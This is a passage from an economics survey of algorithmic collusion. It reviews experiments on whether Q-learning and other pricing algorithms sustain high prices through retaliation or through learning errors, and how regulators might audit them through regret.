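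The Q-learning sellers had 15 possible output levels and remembered only the previous round's price. Even so, they reached an average profit index of 0.76. When Calzolari and colleagues forced one seller to produce more, the other also produced more, and both then gradually cut back.

Green and Porter's sellers count the rounds of a price war to know when to stop, which a seller with a one-round memory cannot do. Under the average learned policy, price wars end without a count. A seller responds to a low price by producing more, but not enough to keep the price that low. The price recovers a little, the next response is milder, and the war fades out. Each response depends on the size of the remaining price drop instead of the number of rounds that have passed. This pattern is an average over 1,000 sessions, and the individual policies varied a great deal.

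To isolate the effect of hidden output, Calzolari and colleagues ran the same market with and without random demand, and with and without visible output:

| What sellers observe | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Only the market price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

With fixed demand, a seller can work out its rival's output from the price, so hiding that output doesn't keep it secret. Hiding it does shrink the Q-table from 3,375 cells to 555, which probably makes learning easier, and profits rose. A regulator who hides competitors' decisions but leaves them easy to infer could therefore make collusion worse.

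When demand is random, sellers can no longer infer a rival's output exactly from the price. Random demand lowered the index by about 0.13 when sellers saw only the price and by 0.04 when they saw both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference of about 0.09 to imperfect monitoring.

They also tried five levels of demand from 250 to 350, with a wider range of outputs. Sellers who saw only the price still scored 0.72, compared with 0.84 for those who saw both outputs. The same subtraction gives an effect of imperfect monitoring of about 0.18, twice the earlier estimate. This second estimate is rougher because its fixed-demand figures are identical to the earlier ones and seem to come from the narrower range of outputs.

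## Tests of whether threats hold the learned prices up

Calvano and colleagues inferred that sellers punish price cuts mainly from what happened after they forced one seller to cut its price. Other researchers have since tested trained sellers in more ways, and some doubt that threats keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the most extensive tests, on 1,024 trained pairs of sellers with learning and exploration switched off.

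A reward-punishment scheme has to make a seller that departs from the usual prices lose more than it gained by departing. In the economist James Friedman's version, the sellers respond to a departure by charging the competitive price forever. Dilip Abreu generalised this to other punishments, which start again if a seller fails to carry out its part. Both versions can punish price rises as well as cuts. Under Friedman's rule, for example, a seller that raised its price would also end the cooperation.

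### A market with two prices

With 15 permitted prices, the number of possible pairs of policies has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all. *Artificial Collusion*, by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, reduces the choice to the competitive price and the monopoly price, which leaves only 256 pairs. Three policies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them:

- Always charge the competitive price.
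- Charge the monopoly price only if both sellers charged it last round (grim trigger).
- Charge the monopoly price if both sellers charged the same price last round, whichever it was, and otherwise the competitive price (win-stay, lose-shift).

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both punish a price cut, but only win-stay, lose-shift ends the punishment. After a cut, two sellers using it charge the competitive price for one round and then return to the monopoly price.

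In 1,000 simulations, 41 per cent of the Q-learning pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 per cent with grim trigger and 3.6 per cent with competitive pricing. The other 53 per cent did not reach an equilibrium. Both sellers still charged the monopoly price about 75 per cent of the time, so at least two-fifths of the high prices came from pairs without a working reward-punishment scheme. Den Boer and colleagues stress that many pairs failed to find such a scheme, but the more than two-fifths that succeeded are also the clearest evidence that Q-learning can find one. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise found that the most successful Q-learners in a simple market used win-stay, lose-shift.

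The same researchers built a pair of policies that imitates punishment. After seller A undercuts seller B, both charge the competitive price for one round. Otherwise, both charge the monopoly price. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both prices fall and then recover, and A loses money at any discount factor above about 0.27. This is the published pattern. But A never responds when B cuts, so B could undercut A forever and earn 9 per cent more. Forcing B to cut would have shown this, so the example is mainly a warning against testing only one seller or only one kind of departure.

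### Price rises, and a return from everywhere

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original test in the market with 15 prices. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers returned to their old prices or cycle, after 4.7 rounds on average. These results reproduce the published pattern, so it was not an artifact of one team's code.

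They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its price, from its usual 1.78 to about 1.51, before both sellers returned to their usual prices. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found these price wars after price rises. They also found pairs that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them.

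The response to a price rise is odd because there is no need to deter one. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that alone raises its price from 1.775 to 1.925 sees its profit for the round fall from 0.32 to 0.26, while its rival's rises to 0.40. The rival still responds with a price war. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that this is still genuine collusion because grim trigger also punishes price rises, though they find it puzzling that sellers would learn this by trial and error. They are right that a collusive scheme may, by definition, respond to every departure, so the test with price rises cannot refute punishment. But it does make it harder to conclude that sellers learned to respond to price cuts because cuts are harmful.

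Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give more weight to the return to the old prices. Once two policies are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two. Each of the 225 states can therefore lead to only one next state, and every path must eventually enter a loop or settle in a single state. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all paths ended in the same loop or state, so the return by itself is little evidence of cooperation.

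One test used 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers to measure how much of this comes from training. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials and took 14 rounds on average, compared with 99 per cent and five rounds for trained pairs. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but much of the effect occurs without it.

However, sellers can still be punishing price cuts when their prices return to the same point from every state. Two win-stay, lose-shift sellers return to the monopoly price from all four states of the two-price market, and their strategies form a true reward-punishment equilibrium. Whether a scheme deters departures depends on how much the departing seller loses while prices return. The paths after a price cut and after a price rise must end at the same point, but they can differ before then, contrary to what Lopes de Moraes and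 De Losso argue.

Another of their tests compared each seller's response to its rival's last price with the most profitable response in a single round. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.18. This is poor evidence against a threat, because a punishing seller is not supposed to maximise its profit in the current round. Grim trigger would also do badly on this test. More usefully, they wrote two punishing policies by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and fitted both into the 225-state table the sellers used. The sellers' tables could therefore have held a clear punishment rule, but training did not produce one recognisable by inspection.

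### Sellers who meet a stranger

A seller that has learned to cooperate and to punish might do so with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by rematching trained sellers, with exploration switched off but learning left on. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the sellers adapted, it rose again to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the original training time. They concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific".

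Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off, which separates what a policy has already learned from what it can relearn. They used a similar market with 20 permitted prices and several levels of cost. Sellers that had trained together had a profit index between 0.70 and 0.87. Sellers paired from different training runs earned roughly competitive profits however long they played, even though the runs differed only in their random numbers. When the new partner also had different costs, the index fell by 72 per cent on average. Profits recovered if the sellers kept learning, but so slowly that the researchers doubt a company could wait that long.

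They attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each policy suits the partner it trained with and few others. Two of their pairs had settled on the same high price but fought quite different price wars after a price cut. A seller from one pair could not follow the other pair's sequence of prices back to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test in the original 15-price market. Across 2,000 random rematchings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Sellers whose original pairs had converged to the same price had nearly the same index, 0.138. They conclude that collusion here is a convention within a pair, not a strategy that either seller has.

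This convincingly describes what the sellers learned, but it does not show that threats were absent within the original pairs. If one pair uses grim trigger with a price of $6 and another uses it with $5.50, each rule sustains cooperation within its own pair, but a seller from one pair will never cooperate with a seller from the other. Even the result for pairs with matching prices has a similar explanation. The index averages over all 225 starting states, and from most of them the two sellers must get back to their usual prices together. If both had charged the same constant price in training and started there, they would have stayed there.

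The same difficulty affects another test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of the 2,048 sellers with a scripted partner that would cooperate until undercut and then charge the competitive price forever. Both started at a cooperative price. Within four rounds 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut the partner, and they never restored cooperation. An optimising seller would have tried to avoid triggering the punishment, but a frozen seller cannot learn how its partner behaves. Even a seller with a real punishment scheme would treat the starting price as a departure if it differed from the price the seller settled on in training. The result shows that the sellers have no general ability to take retaliation into account, which is unsurprising because they are lookup tables.

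Eschenbaum and colleagues did find that high prices could survive rematching when each seller saw only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, such sellers still learned high prices, and they charged virtually the same prices when matched with a stranger as with their original partner. A seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot retaliate directly, so these prices may not be tacit collusion in the sense used here. Incentives might still support them, because Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found schemes in which a seller that cuts its price is punished by its own later behaviour. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that if only certain designs collude reliably with strangers, competition authorities should look for firms that coordinate their designs.

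### One price cut and the best possible plan

The main disagreement is whether a price cut is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the usual test, a one-round price cut, lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. They then calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its frozen partner, allowing the seller to choose a new price in every state. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following a best plan, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

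The two results are compatible because the seller acts differently after the cut. In the usual test it returns immediately to its learned policy, so it joins the price war and then helps restore the old price, but the best plan can do something else. An invented example shows how much this can matter. In the simple market where both sellers earn $36 at a price of $6, B's frozen policy matches A's cut to $4.50. If A then cuts to $4, B follows, and both later return to $6. If A stays at $4.50 instead, B returns to $6 alone.

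| Round | A cuts once, then follows its learned policy: prices of A and B | A's profit | A charges $4.50 throughout: prices of A and B | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.50, $6.00 | $40.50 | $4.50, $6.00 | $40.50 |
| 2 | $4.00, $4.50 | $34.00 | $4.50, $4.50 | $33.75 |
| 3 | $4.00, $4.00 | $32.00 | $4.50, $6.00 | $40.50 |
| 4 | $6.00, $6.00 | $36.00 | $4.50, $4.50 | $33.75 |
| Total | | $142.50 | | $148.50 |

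Four rounds at $6 would have earned A $144. Against the same partner, a single price cut earns A $1.50 less than that, while a persistent cut earns $4.50 more. In the usual test, part of the punishment comes from A's own learned policy, which prolongs the price war.

The actual gains are too large to come from undercutting alone. If both sellers charge 1.78 and one never reacts, the other can raise its profit by only about 10 per cent. To gain 17.5 per cent in such a pair, a seller's plan must lead its partner to charge more than 1.78 in some rounds. The frozen policies evidently contain states in which a seller charges a high price for no good reason, and a calculation that uses the whole table will find them.

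This conflicts with the 2020 experiment, in which sellers fell only 0.2 per cent short of a best response on average and Calvano and colleagues saw "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the shortfall measures a single change of price followed by a return to the seller's own policy. The description of the method supports this reading, because Calvano and colleagues solved a set of linear equations, which gives the value of a fixed policy. Finding the best policy requires taking a maximum in every state, which is not a linear problem. If this reading is right, the 2020 figures compare sellers' policies with the best single change of price rather than with the best policy.

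Training differences are a less likely explanation. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds. To check whether this mattered, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts until their policies stopped changing, as in the original. The one-round cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the average gain is far above 0.2 per cent.

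Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from these results that prices stay high "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". As exploration fades, the sellers visit only a few states near their usual prices, and their estimates for other states go out of date. This explanation is plausible, but it gives too little weight to the one-round cut, which they describe as a deviation no optimiser would choose. A Q-learning seller does make that deviation, because late in training exploration usually means one random price followed by a return to the learned policy. If this is nearly always unprofitable, the seller has a reason to leave its price alone. Retaliation could therefore help to keep prices high during learning, even though it would not deter a rival who knew the whole policy from deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that it may help stabilise prices against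 such simple cuts.

They also predict, as support, that permitting more prices should weaken coordination if it depends on visiting the same few states. After two million rounds of training in each case, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. At 100 and 200 prices, the pairs barely differed from each other.

That uniformity suggests a simpler explanation. With 200 prices, each table has eight million cells, four times the number of training rounds, so most cells still hold their starting values. In the original experiment, those values were calculated as if the rival chose prices at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, or 0.24 on the price index. If the new study used the same starting values, its sellers with 100 or 200 prices had probably learned very little and were charging the price they began with. Calvano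 and colleagues, who trained until policies were stable, found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices. The corresponding figure for the new study would be about 0.37.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are just missing a chance to earn more. They accept that Q-learning can produce both, and they distinguish the two as they did in 2020, by taking away the sellers' memory or patience.

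Another experiment had two sellers of identical products, with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. When sellers without memory explored at random, they almost always settled on the lowest permitted price above cost, about 1.07. Sellers with memory but hardly any concern for the future also priced competitively. Only sellers with both memory and concern for the future reached high prices, earning more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits. When one of these sellers was forced to cut its price, a price war followed.

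The outcome was different when the sellers explored because their tables started with unrealistically high values, rather than by choosing prices at random. Prices then stayed high even when the sellers lacked memory or patience, and the sellers did not punish forced price cuts. Calvano and colleagues classify this collusion as spurious and attribute it to the way the sellers explored.

These comparisons are the best evidence that retaliation matters. The 2026 tests do not address them, because every seller in those tests had a memory of one round and a discount factor of 0.95. If the high prices did not depend on responses to the rival, it would be hard to explain why removing memory brings them down to cost. The comparisons are still compatible with the 17.5 per cent figure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that deterrence in the original market is incomplete, genuine against a one-round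 price cut but spurious against the best plan, and both sets of results fit that description.

### Whether sellers learn in time

*Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning is too slow to matter to a firm. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's earnings after round 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total value. During the first 165 rounds, the sellers choose prices at random more than 99 per cent of the time. They earn more than competitive profits only because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive one. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that random choice earns 0.280 a round from the original list of prices and 0.172 from a list centred on the competitive price, compared with 0.223 under competition.

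Part of the delay is unavoidable with this method. While a rival chooses mostly at random, no threat can influence it, so punishing it is pointless. In one version of the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only in round 12,308, when exploration had dropped to 29 per cent. After that, both sellers still had to try the monopoly price together often enough to learn its value.

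The figure of 165 rounds depends on taking the discount factor literally. If a round lasts an hour, that would mean a company values next week's profit at almost nothing, which no company does. Frick calculates that even a factor of 0.99 per half-hour would make a dollar a year from now worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ dollars. The discount factor is better understood as a setting of the learning method. But den Boer and colleagues had already tested the obvious correction, which is to move the factor very close to 1. When they did this in the two-price market, the share of pairs that learned a punishing equilibrium fell to zero.

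They add that the simulated sellers use the same program with the same settings and start at the same moment, although a simple alternative pricing rule would earn more. To arrange this, firms would probably need an explicit agreement, which cartel law already covers.

Frick uses a faster learning method, average-reward soft actor-critic, to address the timing objection. It is designed to maximize average profit per round, with no discount factor. Each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, so learning needs fewer rounds. Training lasted 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one price an hour. This is much closer to the couple of years that studies of petrol stations suggest, but still a long time to run an unproven pricing program.

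After training, Frick froze 100 pairs of sellers and forced one-round price cuts. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests, and in those cases the sellers punished it for one round and then raised their prices again by matching each other. In one pair that Frick mapped in detail, prices returned to the high level after small cuts but settled near the competitive level after large ones. This pattern is closer to a graded threat than anything in the Q-learning tables, where prices end up at the same level after nearly every disturbance.

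Frick describes the successful runs as mutual best responses, but his tests do not establish this. He repeated the cut for five rounds and found that 83 per cent of the unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable, but he did not calculate the best possible plan, which is the test that the Q-learning sellers failed. He leaves rematching to future work. The 36 per cent should also be compared with the 41 per cent of cuts that were unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain by undercutting them. At the end, the profit index averaged about 0.30, below the 0.40 that Frick gives for sellers who choose prices at random. Profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a per cent, so most of the sellers without an effective threat had little reason to change their prices.

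Frick also tried another modern method, proximal policy optimisation. It reached a profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 rounds (seven months at one price an hour) by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

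## Why independent learners can reach high prices without threats

The sellers that Frick trained with proximal policy optimisation charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so they were not punishing anyone. In most of the explanations researchers have proposed for such prices, a seller trying to maximise its profit misjudges what a lower price would earn. The explanations differ on what causes the error and what change would remove it.

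### Estimates that go wrong together

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analysed Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices. Each seller keeps only one estimate for each price it can charge. In the paper's simplest market, two sellers with no costs can each charge $0.50 or $2. Total sales are 3 minus the lower price. All customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match.

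| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.25 | $0 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.625 |

The low price earns more whatever the other seller does, so the competitive price is $0.50. But suppose both sellers currently charge $2, and each estimates a profit of 1.00 from the high price and 0.95 from the low one. The learning rate is 0.1 and the sellers ignore future profits, so each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit just earned. In round 1, A happens to explore and charges $0.50, and neither seller explores after that.

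| Round | Prices of A and B | A's estimates for $2 and $0.50 | B's estimates for $2 and $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50, $2.00 | 1.000, 0.980 | 0.900, 0.950 |
| 2 | $2.00, $0.50 | 0.900, 0.980 | 0.900, 0.980 |
| 3 | $0.50, $0.50 | 0.900, 0.945 | 0.900, 0.945 |
| 4 | $0.50, $0.50 | 0.900, 0.913 | 0.900, 0.913 |
| 5 | $0.50, $0.50 | 0.900, 0.884 | 0.900, 0.884 |
| 6 | $2.00, $2.00 | 0.910, 0.884 | 0.910, 0.884 |

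A's experiment leaves B without customers, so B's estimate for $2 drops and B switches to $0.50. A then loses its customers in round 2 and switches too. Both now earn only $0.625 at the low price. Their estimates for $2 don't change, because neither seller is charging it. After three rounds, their estimates for the low price fall below those for $2, and both return to $2 at the same time.

Each seller has ended up comparing its profit when both charge $2 with its profit when both charge $0.50. It needs to compare its own prices while the rival's price stays fixed, but the two sellers rarely charge different prices for long enough to do that. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices.

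When A cuts its price, B has no record of the cut and reacts only to its own bad round. To an outsider, the price war that follows would look like punishment, since A earns $3.125 over five rounds instead of $5. A test on frozen policies would distinguish this reaction from punishment, because B would keep charging $2 with learning switched off.

Frequent exploration breaks the coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza worked out how much is needed in a similar game, in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but cooperation can persist if the exploration rate ε is below

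1 − √((2 − g) / g).

This threshold is about 18 per cent for g = 1.2 and 67 per cent for g = 1.8, while researchers usually set ε at 10 per cent or less. Even below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to competition. The proof assumes very small, frequent updates and two players who start with the same estimates, though simulations with unequal starting estimates produced similar cycles. The proof also assumes equal exploration rates, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study unequal ones.

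The same mechanism can divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers choosing which of three search keywords to bid on. Each advertiser's brand had one keyword, and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three was always the better choice for each advertiser. Yet in 18 of 50 runs, both learned not to bid on the other's brand keyword, which doubled their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

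### Learning from prices that nobody charged

Coupling depends on each seller leaving its estimate for a price unchanged while it charges the other price. Suppose instead that after every round each seller also works out what its other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates both estimates. From the same starting point, with both at $2, each calculates that $0.50 would have earned $1.25. After two rounds the estimate for $0.50 reaches 1.007 and both sellers cut to that price. Each now calculates that $2 would have earned nothing, so the estimate for $2 falls to 0.90, then 0.81. Prices do not recover, because that estimate keeps falling faster than the estimate for $0.50.

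In simulations by the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, which Banchio and Mantegazza recount, two sellers with a unit cost of 2 chose among 100 prices up to 10, always taking the one they estimated to be most profitable. Sellers who updated only their estimate for the price they had charged could sustain prices close to the monopoly level, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). Those who updated their estimates for every price charged competitive prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in this market, sellers who learn about all prices at the same speed and explore a little can settle only at 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest permitted prices above cost.

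This kind of updating, called counterfactual or synchronous, requires the seller to know its rival's price and how customers would have responded if the seller had charged a different price. A marketplace can supply some of this information. Google's display advertising auctions, for example, report the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Mantegazza recommend that a market's designer tell participants only what they need to evaluate their alternatives, since publishing every bid might make collusion easier. This caution seems right, because information that corrects learning errors may also help sellers with memory detect and punish price cuts.

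### Too few experiments

A seller can also miss a better price by rarely trying it. In the two-price market, imagine that A's estimates are 1 for the high price and 0.625 for the low one, while B always charges $2. Each trial of $0.50 earns $1.25 and raises its estimate a little, but it takes nine trials for that estimate to exceed the one for $2. If A picks at random in 1 per cent of rounds, and half of those picks are $0.50, nine trials take about 1,800 rounds on average. A seller whose exploration fades sooner will probably stay at $2.

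Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin demonstrated this cause in simulations. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports that their sellers had too little memory to make threats and reached high prices only when the researchers limited their exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored at random often enough. At the other extreme, two sellers that never explore may charge $2 forever if they start with a higher estimate for that price. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers with random starting estimates have a positive probability of locking in high prices permanently, without any punishment.

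### Demand curves that leave out the rival

Instead of using Q-learning, many companies set prices by fitting a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charging the price that looks most profitable, and refitting the curve as new sales come in. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who do this but leave competitors' prices out of the demand curve.

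In the earlier example, with a competitive price of $4 and a monopoly price of $6, A loses two sales if it raises its price by $1 and B does nothing. If B tends to raise its price by $1 at the same time, A loses only one sale. If A ignores B's price, it will conclude that customers are less sensitive to price than they are, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

| Average change in B's price when A's rises by $1 | Sales A appears to lose | Price at which both sellers stay put |
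|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $4.00 |
| 50 cents | 1.5 | $4.80 |
| $1 | 1 | $6.00 |

In the model of Baek and colleagues, the sellers start by trying random prices independently, so their prices are initially uncorrelated. They become correlated later. If both sellers have been experimenting around $3, both fitted curves imply a higher price, and both sellers raise their prices at about the same time. Their data then include joint increases that lost them few sales, which makes a further increase look attractive. Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation persists. If the sellers experiment with small price changes around the same average price and the horizon is long enough, those who start below the competitive price end at the monopoly price, and those who start between the competitive and monopoly prices stay where they are. In the example, starting around $3 leads to $6, and starting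 around $5 leads to $5.

Sellers do not need to start at exactly the same price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all combinations of average starting prices guarantee prices above the competitive level, provided the rest of the model holds. Baek and colleagues also simulated landlords in the Boston area, using published estimates of apartment demand. High rents again emerged, fairly quickly, especially when the landlords' early rents were similar and on the same side of the competitive level.

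Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that prices converge to the competitive level if each seller keeps making independent random price changes that do not shrink. If the changes shrink at a rate that would suit a seller with no competitors, prices can settle at many different levels. In three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price, and one near neither.

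Wu and Zeevi also compared these sellers with others who included the rival's price in their demand curves. One such seller was enough to make the market competitive, and it earned more than a rival who left prices out. They conclude that including competitors' prices is the better choice whatever the others do. Companies that can observe those prices therefore have a reason to fix the error. But the comparison assumes that sellers who ignore each other keep running their costly experiments. If two of them stopped early and happened to settle near $6, both would earn more than under competition and have little immediate reason to change.

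Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai found a more extreme form of joint movement among sellers who ignored their rivals and didn't fit a demand curve. Their sellers followed an upper-confidence-bound rule, which involves no randomness and favours prices that have either earned well or had few trials. According to Baek and colleagues, two sellers who run this rule in a market without random demand move in step from the third round on. In the $4-to-$6 market, they would see profits of $32 at $4, $33.75 at $4.50 and $36 at $6, but never the $40.50 that a seller earns by charging $4.50 against a rival at $6.

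### What no-regret learning guarantees

The methods described so far have no guarantee of performing well when rivals are learning too. No-regret methods do have one. Regret measures how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, with the rival's prices unchanged:

regret per round = (profit of the best single price − actual profit) / number of rounds.

Suppose A charges $2 for ten rounds in the two-price market, while B charges $2 in six of them and $0.50 in four. A earns $6. Charging $0.50 throughout would have earned 6 × 1.25 + 4 × 0.625 = $10, so A's regret is $0.40 per round. With a no-regret method, regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, however the rival behaves.

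Such a method has to randomise. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an opponent who can predict a seller's choice can always make that choice worthless and the alternatives valuable. One method that works is exponential weights. It gives every price a weight, raises the weight in proportion to what the price would have earned, and picks prices with probabilities proportional to their weights. With k prices, n rounds and a highest possible profit of h per round, the expected regret per round is at most

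2h × √(ln k / n).

For 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3.3 per cent of the highest possible profit. It assumes that the seller learns what every price would have earned, as in counterfactual updating.

A stronger standard, called swap regret or calibrated regret, also counts any gain the seller could have made by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the two standards produce different results. Seller 1 can recognise customers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret.

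If every seller's swap regret vanishes, prices become competitive in the markets these researchers study. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary no-regret methods, such as exponential weights, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. The guarantee does not hold when only one seller behaves this way.

### A no-regret seller against fixed random prices

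In that market the highest price is 1, production is free, and customers always buy. The competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, can use any no-regret method. The other draws its price each round from a fixed distribution and never reacts, so it cannot make threats.

Suppose the fixed seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. At a price p, the learner gets the customer with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. It therefore learns to charge about 0.5 and earns an average of 0.25 a round. The fixed seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns an average of 0.125 a round. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

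The fixed seller can do better with a better chosen distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best one for up to 200 permitted prices. With it, each seller earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74. With 100 prices, every price from 0.36 to 0.98 earns the learner the same amount on average. A tiny extra chance that the fixed seller charges 0.99 then makes 0.98 the learner's best choice. The learner sells only when the fixed seller's random price is higher than its own.

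The general theorem covers any second seller that does at least as well as it would by pricing evenly at random. It guarantees that seller only about 1 per cent of the highest price, so the figure of 0.74 rests on the numerical results. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that if the learner has no swap regret, it and the best fixed distribution form an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other pricing method. They present this as a counterexample to the view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

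Neither seller has a rule for punishing the other, but the learner's responses still support the high prices. If the learner kept its price at 0.98, the fixed seller would more than double its profit by charging 0.97 in every round. But the learner is a no-regret seller and would soon learn to undercut a constant price, so undercutting it is a poor plan. Whether this response counts as a threat depends partly on the definition, and a ban on software with explicit punishment rules would not cover it.

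### Auditing a seller by its regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that regulators check each seller's swap regret from its own records, without reading its code. A seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable responses to the market it faced. A seller that keeps its price at $6 for fear of retaliation fails, because it would have earned $4.50 more per round by charging $4.50 while its rival's price stayed the same. Sellers with correlated learning errors also fail, so the auditor does not have to find out which explanation applies.

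The software must record each price, the resulting sales, and the probability of choosing that price. If it charges $5 with a probability of one in ten, the auditor multiplies the sales from those rounds by ten to estimate total sales had it always charged $5. The 2024 version required sellers to try every price occasionally, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement. For a price the seller avoided, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price the seller might have charged, which is the highest figure the data allow.

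The audit has a known weakness when the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs, because the audit then calculates regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result. Hartline and colleagues tested this on memoryless Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, who usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1. It fell to about 0.003 if the regulator thought the cost might be 0.3, because a seller with high costs would charge a high price anyway. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator allowed for a cost of 0.3. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable, and note that third-party software could be required to record the cost its user enters.

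The audit also needs a great deal of data. The test run lasted a million rounds, but with its settings, guaranteeing a reliable verdict at 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 600 trillion. A practical audit might work with far fewer rounds, but without that guarantee. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

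Auditing only one seller would not be enough. In the market with the fixed random prices, the learner could pass the audit while customers paid 0.74. Hartline and colleagues reply that the other seller would fail it, because that seller's swap regret does not vanish.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if somebody changed the sellers' software:

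| Explanation | More exploration | Learning what other prices would have earned | Different software or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Can raise prices by improving learning | Need not lower prices | Prices fall when trained sellers meet strangers |
| Correlated estimates | Competitive prices above a threshold | Competitive prices | A seller that updates every price learns the competitive one, whatever its rival uses |
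| Too few experiments | Lower prices | Lower prices | Little change, unless the new software explores more |
| Identical rules without randomness | Lower prices, if experiments are independent | Lower prices | Lower prices, because sellers stop moving in step |
| Demand curves without rivals' prices | Competitive prices, if independent experiments continue | Competitive prices, if the curve includes rivals | Unequal response times can raise prices |
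| No-regret seller against fixed random prices | Little change | Little change | Competitive prices if neither seller has swap regret |

The entry on unequal response times comes from work by Lin and Sarıtaç that Baek and colleagues describe.

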